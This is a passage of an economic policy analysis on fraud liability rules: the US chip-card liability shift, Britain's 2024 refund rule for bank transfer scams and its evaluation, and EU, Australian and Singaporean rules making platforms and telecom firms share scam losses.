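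The timing of the American switch may have mattered too. When most other countries adopted chips, online shopping was still small and few firms had invested in protecting it. By 2015, American merchants, issuers and networks had several tools against online fraud. Hayashi notes that the online fraud rate stayed above 20 basis points in Australia until 2019 and in France until 2020. The American debit rate was lower than both until very recently. Merchants' existing liability for online fraud may be one reason they had invested early, but Hayashi's data aren't enough to confirm that.

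These data also do not rule out some displacement. They come out every two years, leave out credit cards, and cover only banks with more than $10 billion in assets, whose cards account for over two thirds of debit spending. Hayashi had to assume that these banks' customers divide their spending between shops and the internet the same way other customers do.

The network survey points the other way even for debit cards alone. It found that remote debit fraud rose from 14.7 basis points in 2015 to 17.8 in 2016, according to Hayashi and colleagues' 2018 paper. The two sources differ by about 2 basis points on the 2015 level, which is nearly as large as the change being measured. Both are compatible with a modest shift online, but a surge would be hard to reconcile with Hayashi's figures. The Federal Reserve still said in December 2025 that card fraud shifted from in-person to remote payments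 as chips came in, in its latest debit card report, *Regulation II (Debit Card Interchange Fees and Routing)*.

### Fuel pumps and cash machines

Fuel pumps are a more direct test of whether criminals seek out uncovered channels, because the networks gave pump owners extra time. The liability date for pumps was originally October 2017. NAFCU's *Visa, MasterCard push EMV liability shift for gas pumps to 2020* reports a delay to October 2020, which Visa attributed to pumps' complicated infrastructure and specialised technology. After the pandemic interrupted the work, Visa (2020) moved its date to 17 April 2021, and the other three big networks chose 16 April, according to Blom's *Card Firms Postpone EMV Deadline* (2020). For the five and a half years between the shop and pump deadlines, criminals could therefore use copied cards at pumps, whose owners had less reason than shops to prevent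 the fraud.

By the end of 2019, fuel pumps accounted for 17% of the in-person fraud losses reported to Mastercard in the United States. Mastercard (2020) said fraud was "migrating" to them at an accelerated pace. Over the previous four years, the counterfeit fraud rate at merchants with chip terminals had fallen by 88%. Mastercard had a reason to emphasize the shift to pumps, because it wanted fuel stations to upgrade. It also gave no earlier figure for pumps, so the 17% doesn't show how much fraud had moved there.

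Hayashi and colleagues report that fuel stations' losses from in-person fraud rose from 1.31 basis points in the year to September 2014 to 5.28 in the first year of the new rule. They take this as a sign that fraud itself had increased, since the later deadline for fuel stations had not arrived. But that deadline applied only to the pumps. Ordinary shop terminals came under the rule in 2015, and many stations have a shop, so some of the extra losses may be from counterfeit cards used at the counter, for which the rule would have shifted liability to the stations.

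The evidence from after April 2021 is less clear. Only 48% of fuel merchants met the deadline, according to a survey by the payments firm ACI Worldwide, reported in Convenience Store News. In the same article, a software supplier predicted that fraud would move from stations that had converted to those that had not. Between 2021 and 2023, counterfeit debit fraud fell on dual-message networks but rose on single-message ones, so the national figures don't show whether upgrading the pumps reduced fraud.

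Australia's cash machines offer clearer evidence. Shops there became liable in 2013 or 2014, depending on the card network, but the payments industry gave cash machines until the end of 2016 to accept chips. Counterfeit fraud rose after shops became liable, then fell in 2017 to its lowest level since the switch to chips began. King attributes this pattern to criminals who kept using copied cards at cash machines until those machines accepted chips too.

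Most counterfeit fraud on British cards took place in person abroad. King suggests that it fell in 2016 and 2017 because other countries, above all the United States, were adopting chip cards.

A card counterfeiter can use the same equipment and stolen data at fuel pumps, cash machines and foreign shops. Online fraud requires different skills, such as getting past a retailer's screening and collecting the goods. The pattern resembles familiarity decay in street crime, the tendency of displaced offenders to favor places, targets and methods they already know.

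### Who paid

The rule clearly changed who paid for fraud, whatever its effect on the amount of fraud. In Hayashi and colleagues' data, merchants' losses from in-person fraud rose from 1.02 basis points before the rule to 6.88 in its first year. The overall fraud rate on swiped payments did not rise in the same period, so most of the increase came from losses shifting to merchants. The exact size of the increase is uncertain because the two samples came from partly different payment processors.

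By 2021, merchants bore 7.9 basis points of in-person fraud on dual-message debit cards, issuers bore 4.3, and cardholders bore 2.5. Total in-person fraud on these networks had grown from 10.1 basis points in 2017 to 14.9, yet issuers were losing less than in 2015. This weakened the incentives of issuers and networks, which were best placed to fix the problem because they decide whether a card needs a PIN, while a merchant can only buy a terminal. The bank survey in Gerdes and colleagues' report suggests that PINs matter a lot. In 2015, in-person fraud came to 3.99 basis points on payments and withdrawals with a PIN and 12.78 on payments without one.

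Across all debit fraud, including online fraud, the Federal Reserve found an even larger change in who bears the losses:

| Share of debit fraud losses | 2011 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Merchants | 38.3% | 49.9% |
| Issuers | 59.8% | 28.3% |
| Cardholders | under 1.8% | 21.8% |

The 2015 rule explains only some of this. The Federal Reserve attributes much of the merchants' increase to the growth of online shopping, where merchants were already liable. The cardholders' increase is harder to explain, because the rule was supposed to move losses only between banks and merchants, and neither the law nor the networks' rules on consumer protection changed between 2011 and 2021. Hayashi suggests that issuers may have become stricter about refunds, or cardholders slower to report fraud, but says the cause is unknown. Prepaid cards account for part of the increase, since their holders bore 56.3% of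 the fraud on them in 2023.

### Moving online losses back to the issuer

Online merchants can shift liability for fraud to the card issuer by using 3D Secure, a protocol that requires further proof of the buyer's identity, such as a one-time password or a fingerprint. If a payment passes this check but turns out to be fraudulent, the issuer generally pays.

France's central bank led a national campaign to adopt 3D Secure. By 2017, 73% of French merchants supported it and it covered 41% of card-not-present payments, according to King. Domestic payments that used 3D Secure had a fraud rate of 6 basis points. The fraud rate for all remote payments on French cards fell by about 4 basis points a year from 2015 to 2017, and by about 2 a year from 2017 to 2019.

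American merchants could also shed liability for online fraud by using 3D Secure, but relatively few did. One likely reason is that an extra step at checkout makes some buyers give up. In 2019, merchants lost 15 basis points to online fraud on dual-message debit cards ($1.50 per $1,000 of sales). Suppose 3D Secure would have eliminated that loss but driven away 1% of buyers, and that the merchant makes a 20% profit on each sale (both percentages are invented). Per $1,000 of sales, the merchant would save $1.50 in fraud and lose $2 in profit, so it would do better to accept the fraud. This calculation leaves out the losses that fall on issuers and cardholders, who have no say in the merchant's choice.

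From July 2019, Australia's payments industry body required stronger authentication from merchants whose online fraud stayed above both 20 basis points and A$50,000 a quarter, and set a separate limit of 15 basis points for issuers. Two thirds of the merchants over the limit quickly got back under it. The remote fraud rate on Australian cards fell from 23.9 basis points in 2018 to 17.1 in 2019, though the scheme was in force for only half of 2019 and can't explain the whole drop.

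Fraud rates on American debit cards are still higher than those on cards in Australia and the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). In 2023, in-person fraud was 14.2 basis points on American dual-message debit cards and 5.1 on single-message ones, compared with 1.0 on Australian cards and 0.7 in the European Economic Area. Online fraud rates on American debit cards were also higher than Australia's 19.2 basis points and the European Economic Area's 10.3.

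The liability rule got American shops to install chip terminals. But countries with much less fraud have generally also adopted PINs in shops and stronger checks online, often under pressure from a government or central bank. The Kansas City Fed (2013) pointed out that some of the large falls in fraud abroad came from removing the magnetic stripe and improving authentication for remote payments, not from the chip itself.

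Card statistics also exclude any fraud that moved away from cards. French card fraud fell by nearly 10% in 2017, while cheque fraud rose by 9%. In Britain, losses from criminals breaking into online bank accounts rose from £51.2 million in 2011 to £121.4 million in 2017. British banks' first published figure for authorised push payment fraud was £236.0 million, for 2017. King suggests that online and telephone banking may have become easier targets once cards were harder to abuse. Push payment fraud could have grown for the same reason, but a single year's figure can't show whether it did.

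## Britain's refund rule for bank transfer scams

British customers lost £459.7 million to authorised push payment fraud in 2023, according to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026). That is almost double the first figure the banks published, for 2017, although figures before 2020 aren't strictly comparable. Since 7 October 2024, British banks have had to refund most consumers who fall for these scams. In the rule's first year, losses on the transfers it mainly targets seem to have dropped by about a fifth. Some of the fraud probably moved to payments the rule leaves out, but the main evaluation could not measure how much.

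Refunds used to depend on where the victim banked. Many large banks had signed a voluntary 2019 code, and its members returned 68% of what their customers lost in 2023. Firms outside the code returned 17%, excluding TSB, which had its own refund guarantee. These figures come from Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned. Under the code, the scammer's bank generally paid nothing.

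### What the rule requires

The Payment Systems Regulator wrote the rule for Faster Payments, Britain's network for near-instant bank transfers. It applies to payment service providers (PSPs), which are banks and other firms that send or receive payments for customers. The sending PSP must refund a scam victim's loss up to £85,000, normally within five business days, and the receiving PSP then pays half of the refund. The Bank of England set similar terms for CHAPS, a network for large transfers that carries fewer than 200 of these scams a year.

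If the father who sent £1,000 after hearing his daughter's cloned voice claims a refund, his bank may deduct an excess of up to £100. If it deducts the full £100, he gets £900 back, and his bank and the receiving bank lose £450 each. His bank can refuse to pay only if he was grossly negligent in one of four ways: ignoring a clear warning about the payment, reporting the scam late (the limit is 13 months after the last payment), refusing reasonable requests for information, or refusing to involve the police. If he was vulnerable in a way that made it harder to protect himself, the bank can't refuse on these grounds or deduct the excess.

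The rule leaves out a good deal:

- Payments to accounts abroad.
- Payments to cryptocurrency exchanges.
- Transfers between a person's own accounts, unless someone else controls the receiving one.
- Transfers between two customers of the same PSP, which don't use the Faster Payments network.
- Card payments, cash and most other ways of paying.
- Disputes with a genuine seller about the quality or delivery of goods.
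- Payments by all but the smallest businesses and charities. A business qualifies only if it has fewer than ten staff and a small turnover or balance sheet.

Whether the father is owed a refund therefore depends partly on the route the money takes. If he moves £1,000 to his own account at a second bank and sends it to the scammer from there, the rule covers the second transfer. If he sends the money to a crypto exchange, buys cryptocurrency and sends that to the scammer, neither his bank nor the exchange owes him a refund under the rule.

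Britain's refund rule comes close to strict liability for payment service providers (PSPs), because a bank with excellent checks still pays when a scam gets past them. Under the American card rule, by contrast, a shop could escape nearly all liability for counterfeit cards by installing a chip terminal. Shavell's reasoning implies that near-strict liability gives PSPs a motive to delay or refuse risky payments as well as screen them.

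The rule changed some PSPs' incentives much more than others'. Every PSP now pays for scam money arriving in its accounts, which hardly any did before. PSPs outside the old code also became liable for scam payments their customers send. But a code member that used to bear the full cost of refunding its customers can now recover half from the receiving PSP, so its incentive to stop outgoing scams may have weakened.

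### How much fraud fell

The rule applied to all payment service providers at once, so none could serve as a control group, and Frontier Economics judged other countries too different to use as one. It therefore compared the months before the rule with the months after.

The regulator used its legal powers to obtain monthly records from 23 PSPs. The main series uses 19 of them, which handle 95% of Faster Payments between them, and scales their losses up to the whole market. The evaluators then fitted this equation:

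monthly losses = a + b₁ × transition + b₂ × after + summer effects + error

"Transition" equals 1 from January to September 2024 and 0 otherwise, and "after" equals 1 from October 2024 to September 2025. So a is the usual monthly loss between April and December 2023, and b₂ is how far losses under the rule differed from that level. The transition has its own term because the regulator published the final rules in December 2023 and PSPs began preparing. The summer effects allow for losses that peak between June and September every year.

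The estimate of b₂ was a fall of £6.1 million a month (21%), or £73 million a year. The estimated fall was £7.0 million a month with the transition starting three months earlier, £5.5 million with it starting three months later, and £7.7 million without the summer terms. Random variation between months is very unlikely to explain a fall this large. But b₂ includes the effect of everything that changed between the two periods, not just the rule.

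People did not simply make fewer transfers. Scam losses fell from £181 to £116 for every £1 million sent.

The number of scam payments fell from 39,600 a month to 34,700, a smaller drop than in their value, and then climbed to 44,600 in June 2025, above its 2023 peak. Most of that increase came from purchase scams, in which the victim pays for goods that never arrive. Some PSPs also said that scammers had begun asking victims for several small payments because new checks were catching large ones. The new method still uses the covered channel and seems to have earned scammers less than the old one.

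### What caused the fall

Frontier Economics relies heavily on comparing how much the worst and best PSPs improved. Before the rule, the PSPs with the worst inbound rates received 25 to 40 times as much scam money, relative to all the transfers they received, as those with the best. The five worst then cut their rates by 52% to 94%. Among the five best, the largest cut was 23%, and some made none. The pattern was similar for outbound rates, which measure scam payments that customers send. The five worst PSPs cut theirs by 43% to 88%, while results for the five best ranged from a 36% cut to a 64% increase. This is what one would expect if liability worked, because the PSPs with the most fraud had the most to lose from the rule.

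Regression to the mean would produce a similar pattern. Suppose a small PSP receives £500 million in nine months, and scam money usually makes up £200 of every million, or £100,000 in total. One extra scam of £100,000 doubles its rate and puts it among the worst performers. If no such scam occurs the following year, its rate halves, even if its checks haven't changed. Likewise, a PSP that was lucky in 2023 will probably look worse later, which may partly explain that 64% increase.

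Luck probably explains some of the pattern, particularly among small PSPs, but it is unlikely to explain most of it, because the gap between the best and worst PSPs was very large, and so were the cuts. Regression to the mean among PSPs also can't explain the fall in the market as a whole, because some firms' rates fall towards the average while others' rise. The whole market could have had an unusually bad 2023, but UK Finance's total for that year was the lowest since 2020. A better test would rank PSPs by their rates in one part of 2023 and measure the later fall from their rates in another part, so that the same bad luck could not affect both.

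Other policies are a more serious alternative explanation. Confirmation of Payee, a service that checks whether the name a customer enters matches the account, expanded in October 2023 and again in October 2024. Frontier Economics argues that most of its effect came earlier, because the largest banks had used it since 2020 and it already covered about 90% of transactions. That is reasonable for the market total, but the later expansions brought in smaller PSPs, and the firms with the worst fraud rates tended to be outside the old code, so name-checking may have contributed to some of the largest cuts. On 30 October 2024, a new law also gave PSPs more time to hold suspicious payments. The refund rule was only three weeks old, so a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects of the two. They may also have worked together, since the refund rule gave PSPs a financial reason to use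 the extra time.

One payment service provider outside the old code said in an interview that it had expected its annual losses under the rule to reach £15 million or £20 million. After a review led by its chief executive, the firm built new fraud-detection models, began holding suspicious payments and monitored incoming money more closely. It called the need to reduce its financial exposure "the main driver behind the investment". Its actual losses were about 50% below its forecast.

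An account from a large member of the old code is more informative, because the rule affected one side of its business much more than the other. The bank said it had already planned its changes to outgoing payments. But it said the 50:50 split strengthened the case for spending on detecting mule accounts, which scammers use to receive and move stolen money, though it admitted it might have worked on detecting them anyway.

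These are firms' own accounts of their motives, and many firms also mentioned protecting customers and keeping up with more sophisticated scams. Frontier Economics concludes that the rule drove the fall "at least partially". When it announced the results, the Payment Systems Regulator described the whole £73 million as "due to the policy", a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

### Why the banks reported a rise

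Three weeks before the evaluation came out, UK Finance, the banks' trade body, published figures that appeared to show the opposite. Its members' losses from push payment fraud rose 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million. Consumers' domestic losses over Faster Payments, the closest match to what the evaluation measured, rose 20%.

The two sources date scams differently. If a woman puts money into a fake investment fund in March 2024, realises in September 2025 that it was a scam, and gets her bank's decision a month later, UK Finance counts her loss in 2025, when the bank closed the claim. An analysis by scam date counts it in March 2024, before the rule took effect. Victims of investment scams take up to 18 months on average to report them, according to a claims company that supplied data to the evaluation. Losses to investment scams also grew fastest, by 40% to £221.5 million, and made up 38% of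 all losses in 2025.

Frontier Economics checked this explanation by re-sorting its own records by claim date. Losses were then 20% higher in the second half of 2025 than in the second half of 2023, close to the 21% rise in UK Finance's figures without investment scams. The fall appears only when Frontier Economics sorts losses by the date of the scam.

That answers the accusation that one set of figures must be wrong, but it doesn't completely explain the rise. A person who buys concert tickets that never arrive usually finds out quickly, yet reported losses from purchase scams rose by 20% in 2025, to £118.1 million. UK Finance says that late reporting alone does not account for the rapid growth in purchase, investment, romance and advance fee scams. (In an advance fee scam, the victim pays a fee to release a larger sum or secure a deal that does not exist.)

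Late reporting could also affect the evaluation's own estimate. To treat old and new scams alike, the evaluators counted only losses that victims reported within six months. For scams between April and December 2023, this captured 80% of the losses reported so far. If scammers have since shifted towards frauds that victims take longer to notice, the six-month count now captures a smaller share, and the true fall is smaller than the estimated 21%. There would be no fall if the share had dropped to about 63%, which is 79% of 80%. A drop that large seems unlikely, but a smaller one is plausible, because investment scams grew from 23% of UK Finance's total losses in 2023 to 38% in 2025.

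The PSPs also supplied their records in December 2025, before victims of scams from July to September had had a full six months to report them. Unless the evaluators corrected for this, they somewhat overstated the fall. Repeating the evaluation with another year or two of claims would resolve much of the uncertainty.

### Where the fraud may have gone

Several kinds of fraud outside the rule grew while covered losses fell, but others shrank.

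| Losses mostly or wholly outside the rule | 2023 | 2025 | In the evaluation's measured total? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers' transfers to accounts abroad | £21m | £60m | No |
| Transfers to crypto exchanges | £59m | £153m | Mostly |
| Push payment fraud on business accounts | £83m | £76m | Only the smallest businesses |
| Card fraud | £551m | £595m | No |
| Break-ins to online, phone and mobile banking | £152m | £104m | No |

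International transfers show the clearest sign of displacement. Losses were fairly stable from 2020 to 2023, then rose sharply from 2024, as PSPs were tightening their checks on domestic payments. A scammer who can no longer keep a British account open has an obvious reason to use a foreign one. If the rule caused the whole £39 million increase, the displacement ratio on this channel is 39 ÷ 73, or about 0.53. The true ratio is probably lower, since some of the increase might have happened anyway. But it could be higher, because the international figures count scams by claim date and so miss recent ones that victims haven't reported yet.

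Most PSPs included payments to crypto exchanges in the scam losses they gave the evaluators, even though the rule doesn't cover those payments. The £73 million fall is therefore what remained after rising crypto losses had offset part of a larger fall. Adding the £94 million rise in crypto losses to the other increase would count the same money twice. It would give a combined increase of £133 million, 1.8 times the fall, which would suggest that the rule made fraud worse.

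If the measured total includes the entire crypto increase, losses on other payments must have fallen by about £167 million, and the ratio for the two channels together is 133 ÷ 167, or 0.8. This figure is only a rough illustration, because the crypto estimate comes from a separate survey of 13 PSPs. A few firms also left crypto out of the measured total, which would push the ratio up. But the calculation assumes the rule caused the entire increase on both channels, which almost certainly overstates its effect.

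The timing of the increase in crypto losses does not show clearly whether the rule caused it. Losses were already growing in spring 2023, before PSPs had the final rules. They grew faster during the transition, which fits displacement, but Frontier Economics found that they have fallen slightly since the rule took effect. Ordinary growth in the use of crypto could also explain some of the rise, but the evaluators lacked reliable figures on total crypto payments to test this. They therefore declined to estimate how much of the rise in crypto or international losses the rule had caused.

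Scams between two customers of the same payment service provider (PSP) rose from under 2,000 cases in 2023 to nearly 18,000 in 2025. The average loss fell, and the number is still small compared with the roughly 480,000 scam payments over Faster Payments. But a single firm can see both accounts in these transfers, so the increase is hard to attribute to a lack of information.

The evidence on cards is mixed. Fraud on remote card purchases rose from £360.5 million in 2023 to £423.5 million in 2025, and UK Finance had attributed an earlier increase to criminals adapting to tighter controls on transfers. But losses from break-ins to customers' bank accounts fell by slightly more than total card fraud rose. Some PSPs told the evaluators that spending on transfer scams had also improved their defences against other fraud, which would be a diffusion of benefits.

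Other PSPs, mainly smaller ones, said they had moved staff and money from other kinds of fraud to the scams they now had to refund. If so, fraud the rule doesn't cover could grow even if no criminal changed channel, because the rule led PSPs to put less into stopping it. That growth would still count towards the displacement ratio.

Scammers don't appear to have shifted towards business accounts, even though the rule gave them a reason to by not protecting businesses with ten or more staff. UK Finance reports that business losses fell by 11% in 2025, while losses on personal accounts rose by 26%. This difference is weak evidence that the rule increased fraud against consumers, because businesses are a poor control group. Criminals use different scams on companies, such as fake invoices, and the same bank systems may protect both kinds of customer. The figures also count losses by the date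 of the claim, and consumer losses include many investment scams that take a long time to come to light.

Most people who deal with these scams believe some displacement has happened. One compared fraud to a balloon that bulges elsewhere when squeezed. Frontier Economics also cites research by Balasubramaniam, Mosk and Uettwiller on 1.19 million posts from cybercrime forums, which found that discussion of ways around anti-fraud technology increased after firms deployed it. This shows that criminals look for alternatives, but gives little indication of how much money they make from them.

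### What the rule cost

PSPs spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year because of the rule and a smaller policy of publishing each large bank's fraud record. About three quarters of that went on detecting and preventing fraud, and the rest on handling claims, disputes and reporting. These estimates scale up answers from 17 PSPs, which found it hard to separate the cost of the policies from what they would have spent anyway.

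| Effect | £ million a year |
|---|---|
| Fall in measured scam losses | +73 |
| Extra costs for PSPs | −44 to −56 |
| **Net benefit** | **17 to 29** |
| Fall in scams not yet reported, if they followed the same trend | +18 |
| Rise in international scams, if the rule caused all of it | −39 |
| **Net benefit with both adjustments** | **−4 to 8** |

Frontier Economics still thinks the true net benefit is probably positive, because fraud would have grown without the rule. That may be right, but the estimate depends on an assumption about how much fraud Britain would have had without the rule, which no one can observe. The table also leaves out the distress of being scammed, the inconvenience of delayed payments and any fraud that moved to crypto.

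The table omits refunds because they move a loss from one party to another. Payment service providers refunded 65% of push payment losses after the rule, up from 54% before. The Payment Systems Regulator's figure of 97% covers only claims within the rule's scope. The 65% is a share of all losses, including those the rule excludes, such as many payments to crypto exchanges, and those for which providers rejected claims.

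The higher refund rate gave consumers an extra £39 million a year, and the fall in fraud saved them another £34 million in unrefunded losses. The total amount PSPs refunded did not change, because fraud losses fell as the share they refunded rose. Criminals kept most of the money in either case, and the sending PSPs recovered only 16% of the value of refundable claims.

Individual firms differed widely from these averages. One PSP's annual refunds fell by £14 million while another's rose by £18 million, and for one firm the increase was 2.6% of revenue. So far the evaluators have found no clear evidence that firms have cut back their business in response. The number of Faster Payments kept growing, and no PSP seems to have left the market because of the rule. But PSPs did add delays and checks, mostly on payments they considered risky, and some people in the industry worry that firms will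 eventually drop high-risk customers.

### Whether customers became careless

Before the rule came in, critics warned of moral hazard, meaning that people who expect a refund may take less care. Frontier Economics found no evidence of this, although most of its tests were weak.

PSPs rejected about 3% of claims by value because the customer had not been careful enough. The rate is low, but there is no earlier figure to compare it with, and some PSPs say gross negligence is so hard to prove that they rarely try to prove it. The share of claims from repeat claimants was rising, but the rise began before the rule and did not speed up afterwards.

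The best reason to doubt that moral hazard explains much so far is that few people know about the rule, and a refund they don't expect can't make them careless. In a January 2025 survey, only 24% of consumers had heard of the rule, and about half of recent victims had not tried to get their money back. The first year is therefore a poor guide to what will happen once more people find out. In the same survey, 53% of people who had already received a refund were confident of getting another if they were scammed again, compared with 25% of people who had never been victims.

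If carelessness does spread, several payment service providers expect to see it first in small online purchases. One complained that buyers no longer have a reason to check a stranger selling trainers on Facebook Marketplace. The number of purchase scam payments has risen by more than 10% since the rule took effect. Buyers may have become less careful, or scammers may have moved to small payments because banks are less likely to stop them. The prospect of a refund seems much less likely to make someone careless about a large investment.

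PSPs rejected 0.5% of claims by value because they had confirmed that the customer was lying. Suspected false claims rose from 1,500 to 2,600 a quarter, but all of the increase came from medium and large PSPs outside the old code. Some of those firms had refunded very little before, so customers had less to gain by lying to them.

### AI's part in these scams

The refund doesn't depend on how the scammer deceived the victim. The father gets the same refund whether the caller cloned his daughter's voice with AI or just imitated it, and the developer of the voice model pays nothing either way.

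UK Finance sorts scams by the story the criminal told, the type of payment and where the contact began, so its categories can't show how many scams used AI. BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, which sell fraud detection, write in a foreword to UK Finance's report that criminals use AI to make impersonation more convincing and to get past identity checks when opening accounts. BioCatch recorded a 62% rise in scam attempts at nine British financial institutions in 2025. It attributes the rise to more manipulation of victims but gives no figure for AI's share.

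Losses to impersonation scams, where a convincing voice should help most, fell to record lows in 2025, at £55.5 million for criminals posing as police or bank staff and £36.9 million for other impersonation. These figures don't suggest that cloned voices have overwhelmed the banks. Losses grew in investment scams, which UK Finance blames on fraudulent adverts and social media posts. Some of those adverts may feature AI-made celebrities or politicians, like the likeness of Canada's prime minister in the Ontario case, but the loss figures can't show how many.

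One British bank's experience suggests why better fakes don't necessarily lead to more successful scams. The bank added a notice to its app that tells customers whether it is really calling them, and introduced new rules for spotting suspicious payments. According to Frontier Economics, reports of criminals impersonating the bank then fell by more than 70%. The notice works however convincing the voice is, because customers no longer have to judge the voice. It would not help the father, because his caller claimed to be his daughter rather than his bank.

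AI could matter more on the receiving side. If a scammer opens an account with a faked face or document, the PSP that accepted the fake now pays half of the refunds for scam money sent to that account. Before October 2024 it would usually have paid nothing, so the rule gives PSPs a direct reason to detect AI-made identities. AI may also have made the measured fall in fraud smaller. The evaluators list better AI tools among the reasons that losses might have risen without the rule, but they could not quantify the effect.

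Most of these scams begin outside the banks. In 2025, 66% of cases, accounting for 32% of losses, started online, and another 17% of cases, accounting for 28% of losses, started with a call or text, according to UK Finance. The Payment Systems Regulator has promised to publish data at the end of 2026 on which platforms scammers use to reach victims. Under the refund rule, neither the platforms nor phone companies contribute to refunds.

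## Sharing scam losses with platforms and telecom firms

The European Union, Australia and Singapore have each written rules that, unlike Britain's, can make some platforms or phone companies pay for scam losses. But they cover fewer scams than their publicity suggests. In a typical AI-assisted investment scam, an EU platform would owe the victim's bank nothing, and a victim in Singapore would bear the whole loss. Only Singapore's rules have taken effect so far. Phishing losses there have dropped sharply without a clear shift to other scams, though it is doubtful that the rules caused the drop.

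### When an EU platform must repay a bank

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, reached a deal on the Payment Services Regulation in November 2025. A parliamentary committee approved it by 50 votes to 2 (Agence Europe, *MEPs in committee approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform*, 2026). The Council adopted it by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026 (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). At that point, the full Parliament still had to approve the text. Most of the rules apply 21 months after the regulation enters into force, so they can't apply before August 2028.

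The Council of the EU's April 2026 compromise text, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), entitles consumers to a full refund for one kind of scam in which they authorise the payment themselves. The scammer must have posed as the victim's payment service provider (PSP), using a channel that appears to belong to it, such as its phone number, email address, website or app. A fake copy of the website or app counts. The victim must report the scam promptly to the PSP and the police. The PSP then has 15 business days to pay or explain its refusal, and it must prove any claim that the customer was grossly negligent. Payments that a criminal makes with stolen login details fall under a separate rule for unauthorised payments, which normally requires a refund by the end of the next business day.

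The drafters rejected a refund for every scam as disproportionate, very costly for PSPs and likely to make customers less vigilant. For other scams, the victim gets a refund only if a PSP failed in some way:

- The sending PSP had good reason to suspect fraud but didn't suspend the payment.
- The receiving PSP released the money despite "clear and incontrovertible" reasons to suspect fraud.
- One of the PSPs didn't monitor the payment for fraud, or the sending PSP can't show that both did.
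- A PSP failed to check properly that the payee's name matched the account.

A platform has to repay the payment service provider (PSP) if it knew about illegal content that led to the fraud and didn't remove it promptly. Under EU law, a platform already loses its protection from liability in those circumstances. The new regulation adds a claim between firms, so the PSP refunds its customer first and then recovers the money from the platform. It also requires PSPs to tell platforms about the fraudulent content behind a scam, so PSPs will write many of the notices their own claims depend on.

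The European Parliament's press release *Payment services deal* describes this as a claim for PSPs that have reimbursed defrauded customers, but the compromise text lets a PSP recover only what it refunded for unauthorised payments and for scams in which someone posed as the PSP. A bank that has to refund an investment scam because it ignored obvious warning signs can't use this claim against the platform that ran the advert, even if the platform left the advert up after 20 complaints. Investment scammers often depend on adverts, which most bank impersonators have little need for, so the claim is weakest for the scams in which platforms matter most.

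Even without a complaint, very large platforms and search engines must also ask anyone advertising a regulated financial service for proof of authorisation, make their best efforts to check it, and refuse the advert if they get none. Telecom firms must take measures against impersonation fraud, including faked caller numbers, but the text gives banks no equivalent claim against them. CCIA Europe, a technology industry group, complained that the deal "sides with Big Banks and Telcos", according to Finextra's *European Council and Parliament reach agreement on new payment services regulation*. The complaint is fair about telecom firms, but banks gain only a little, since they still pay first and can pass on only some of their refunds.

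### Paying for a failed duty in Australia and Singapore

On 28 May 2026 the Australian government applied its Scams Prevention Framework to banks, telecom firms and key digital platforms, according to the Treasury's *Albanese Government steps up industry protections to stop scams* (2026). From 31 March 2027 these firms will have to prevent, detect and disrupt scams, and give victims a way to complain. A firm that fails in its duties may have to compensate the victim, but victims have no general right to a refund. The government published draft codes for each industry alongside the announcement. It also said it believes victims with verified losses below A$3,000 should get their money back automatically.

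Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework took effect on 16 December 2024. It covers telecom operators, full banks and certain payment service providers that issue e-wallets, according to Reed Smith's *Singapore to implement Shared Responsibility Framework for phishing scams*. It applies to phishing, in which a scammer tricks someone into giving away login or payment details and then takes their money. If the bank neglected one of its duties, it bears the loss. If the bank met its duties but the telecom firm didn't, the telecom firm pays. If both met their duties, the victim gets nothing under the framework.

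Petir.sg's *Scams, deepfakes, fake news and other online harms are rising globally* (2024), an article in the governing party's magazine, gives the official reason why Singapore's framework covers only phishing. When the government designed the framework, phishing was the main cause of fraudulent payments that customers hadn't knowingly consented to. The article adds that other countries' refund schemes put obligations only on banks, while Singapore's also put them on telecom firms.

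In October 2024, Sylvia Lim, an opposition member of parliament, asked whether victims of other scams, such as malware fraud, would also get a compensation scheme. The minister replied that malware scams had fallen significantly (Leader of the Opposition, *Update on Implementation of Shared Responsibility Framework for Phishing Scams*, 2024). The fall makes a scheme less urgent, but it is a poor reason to leave malware fraud uncovered, because scammers could return to it once phishing gets harder.

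### One investment scam under three sets of rules

In an invented case, a retired woman sees an advert on a large social media site in which an AI-made likeness of her prime minister recommends a fund. She leaves her number, joins a chat group of supposed investors, and sends 20,000 euros or dollars to the fund's account at another domestic bank. The account name matches, and nobody has pretended to be her bank.

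| | European Union | Australia | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | August 2028 at the earliest | 31 March 2027 | 16 December 2024 |
| What triggers payment | Someone posed as the customer's PSP, the payment was unauthorised, or a PSP failed in certain duties | A bank, telecom firm or covered platform failed in its duties | Phishing, plus a failed duty by the bank or telecom firm |
| Who pays for this scam | A PSP if it failed, otherwise the victim | Whichever firms failed, otherwise the victim | The victim |
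| What the platform owes | Nothing to the bank under the new claim | Compensation if it failed in its duties | Nothing |
| Main gap | Investment, romance and family impersonation scams when the PSPs did their job | Crypto exchanges and dating apps | Every scam in which the victim sends the money |

In Britain, the two banks would normally refund her and split the cost, whether or not they had done anything wrong.

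The result depends on the details of the scam. Suppose the scammers call back from what looks like her bank's number, offer to recover the money, and persuade her to send another 5,000. An EU bank would have to refund the 5,000 but not necessarily the original 20,000. Under Singapore's framework, a bank would owe neither amount because she sent both payments herself. But if the scammers had texted her a link to a copy of the bank's website and used her login to take the 5,000, the framework would apply.

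None of the three regimes makes the developer of the AI tool pay, but AI could still affect who does. Under the EU text, a bank or court deciding whether a customer was grossly negligent should consider how new and complex the fraud was, so a convincing fake makes it harder to blame the victim. Cloned voices might also help scammers avoid the refund rule. A caller who sounds exactly like the customer's adviser at the bank may not need to fake the bank's number, and the rule might not cover a call from an ordinary mobile because it didn't come through a channel associated with the bank.

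### How the trigger changes what firms do

Making a platform pay only after a warning gives it a good reason to answer warnings quickly, but much less reason to look for scams itself.

Suppose an advert for a fake banking site goes up on Monday and costs banks €10,000 a day in refunds. A bank reports it on Wednesday evening, and the platform takes it down on Friday evening. The banks have paid out €50,000, but they can recover at most the €20,000 from Thursday and Friday, and less if a court thinks two days was reasonably prompt. If the scammer posts a new version on Saturday, the platform probably owes nothing for it until it learns about that version.

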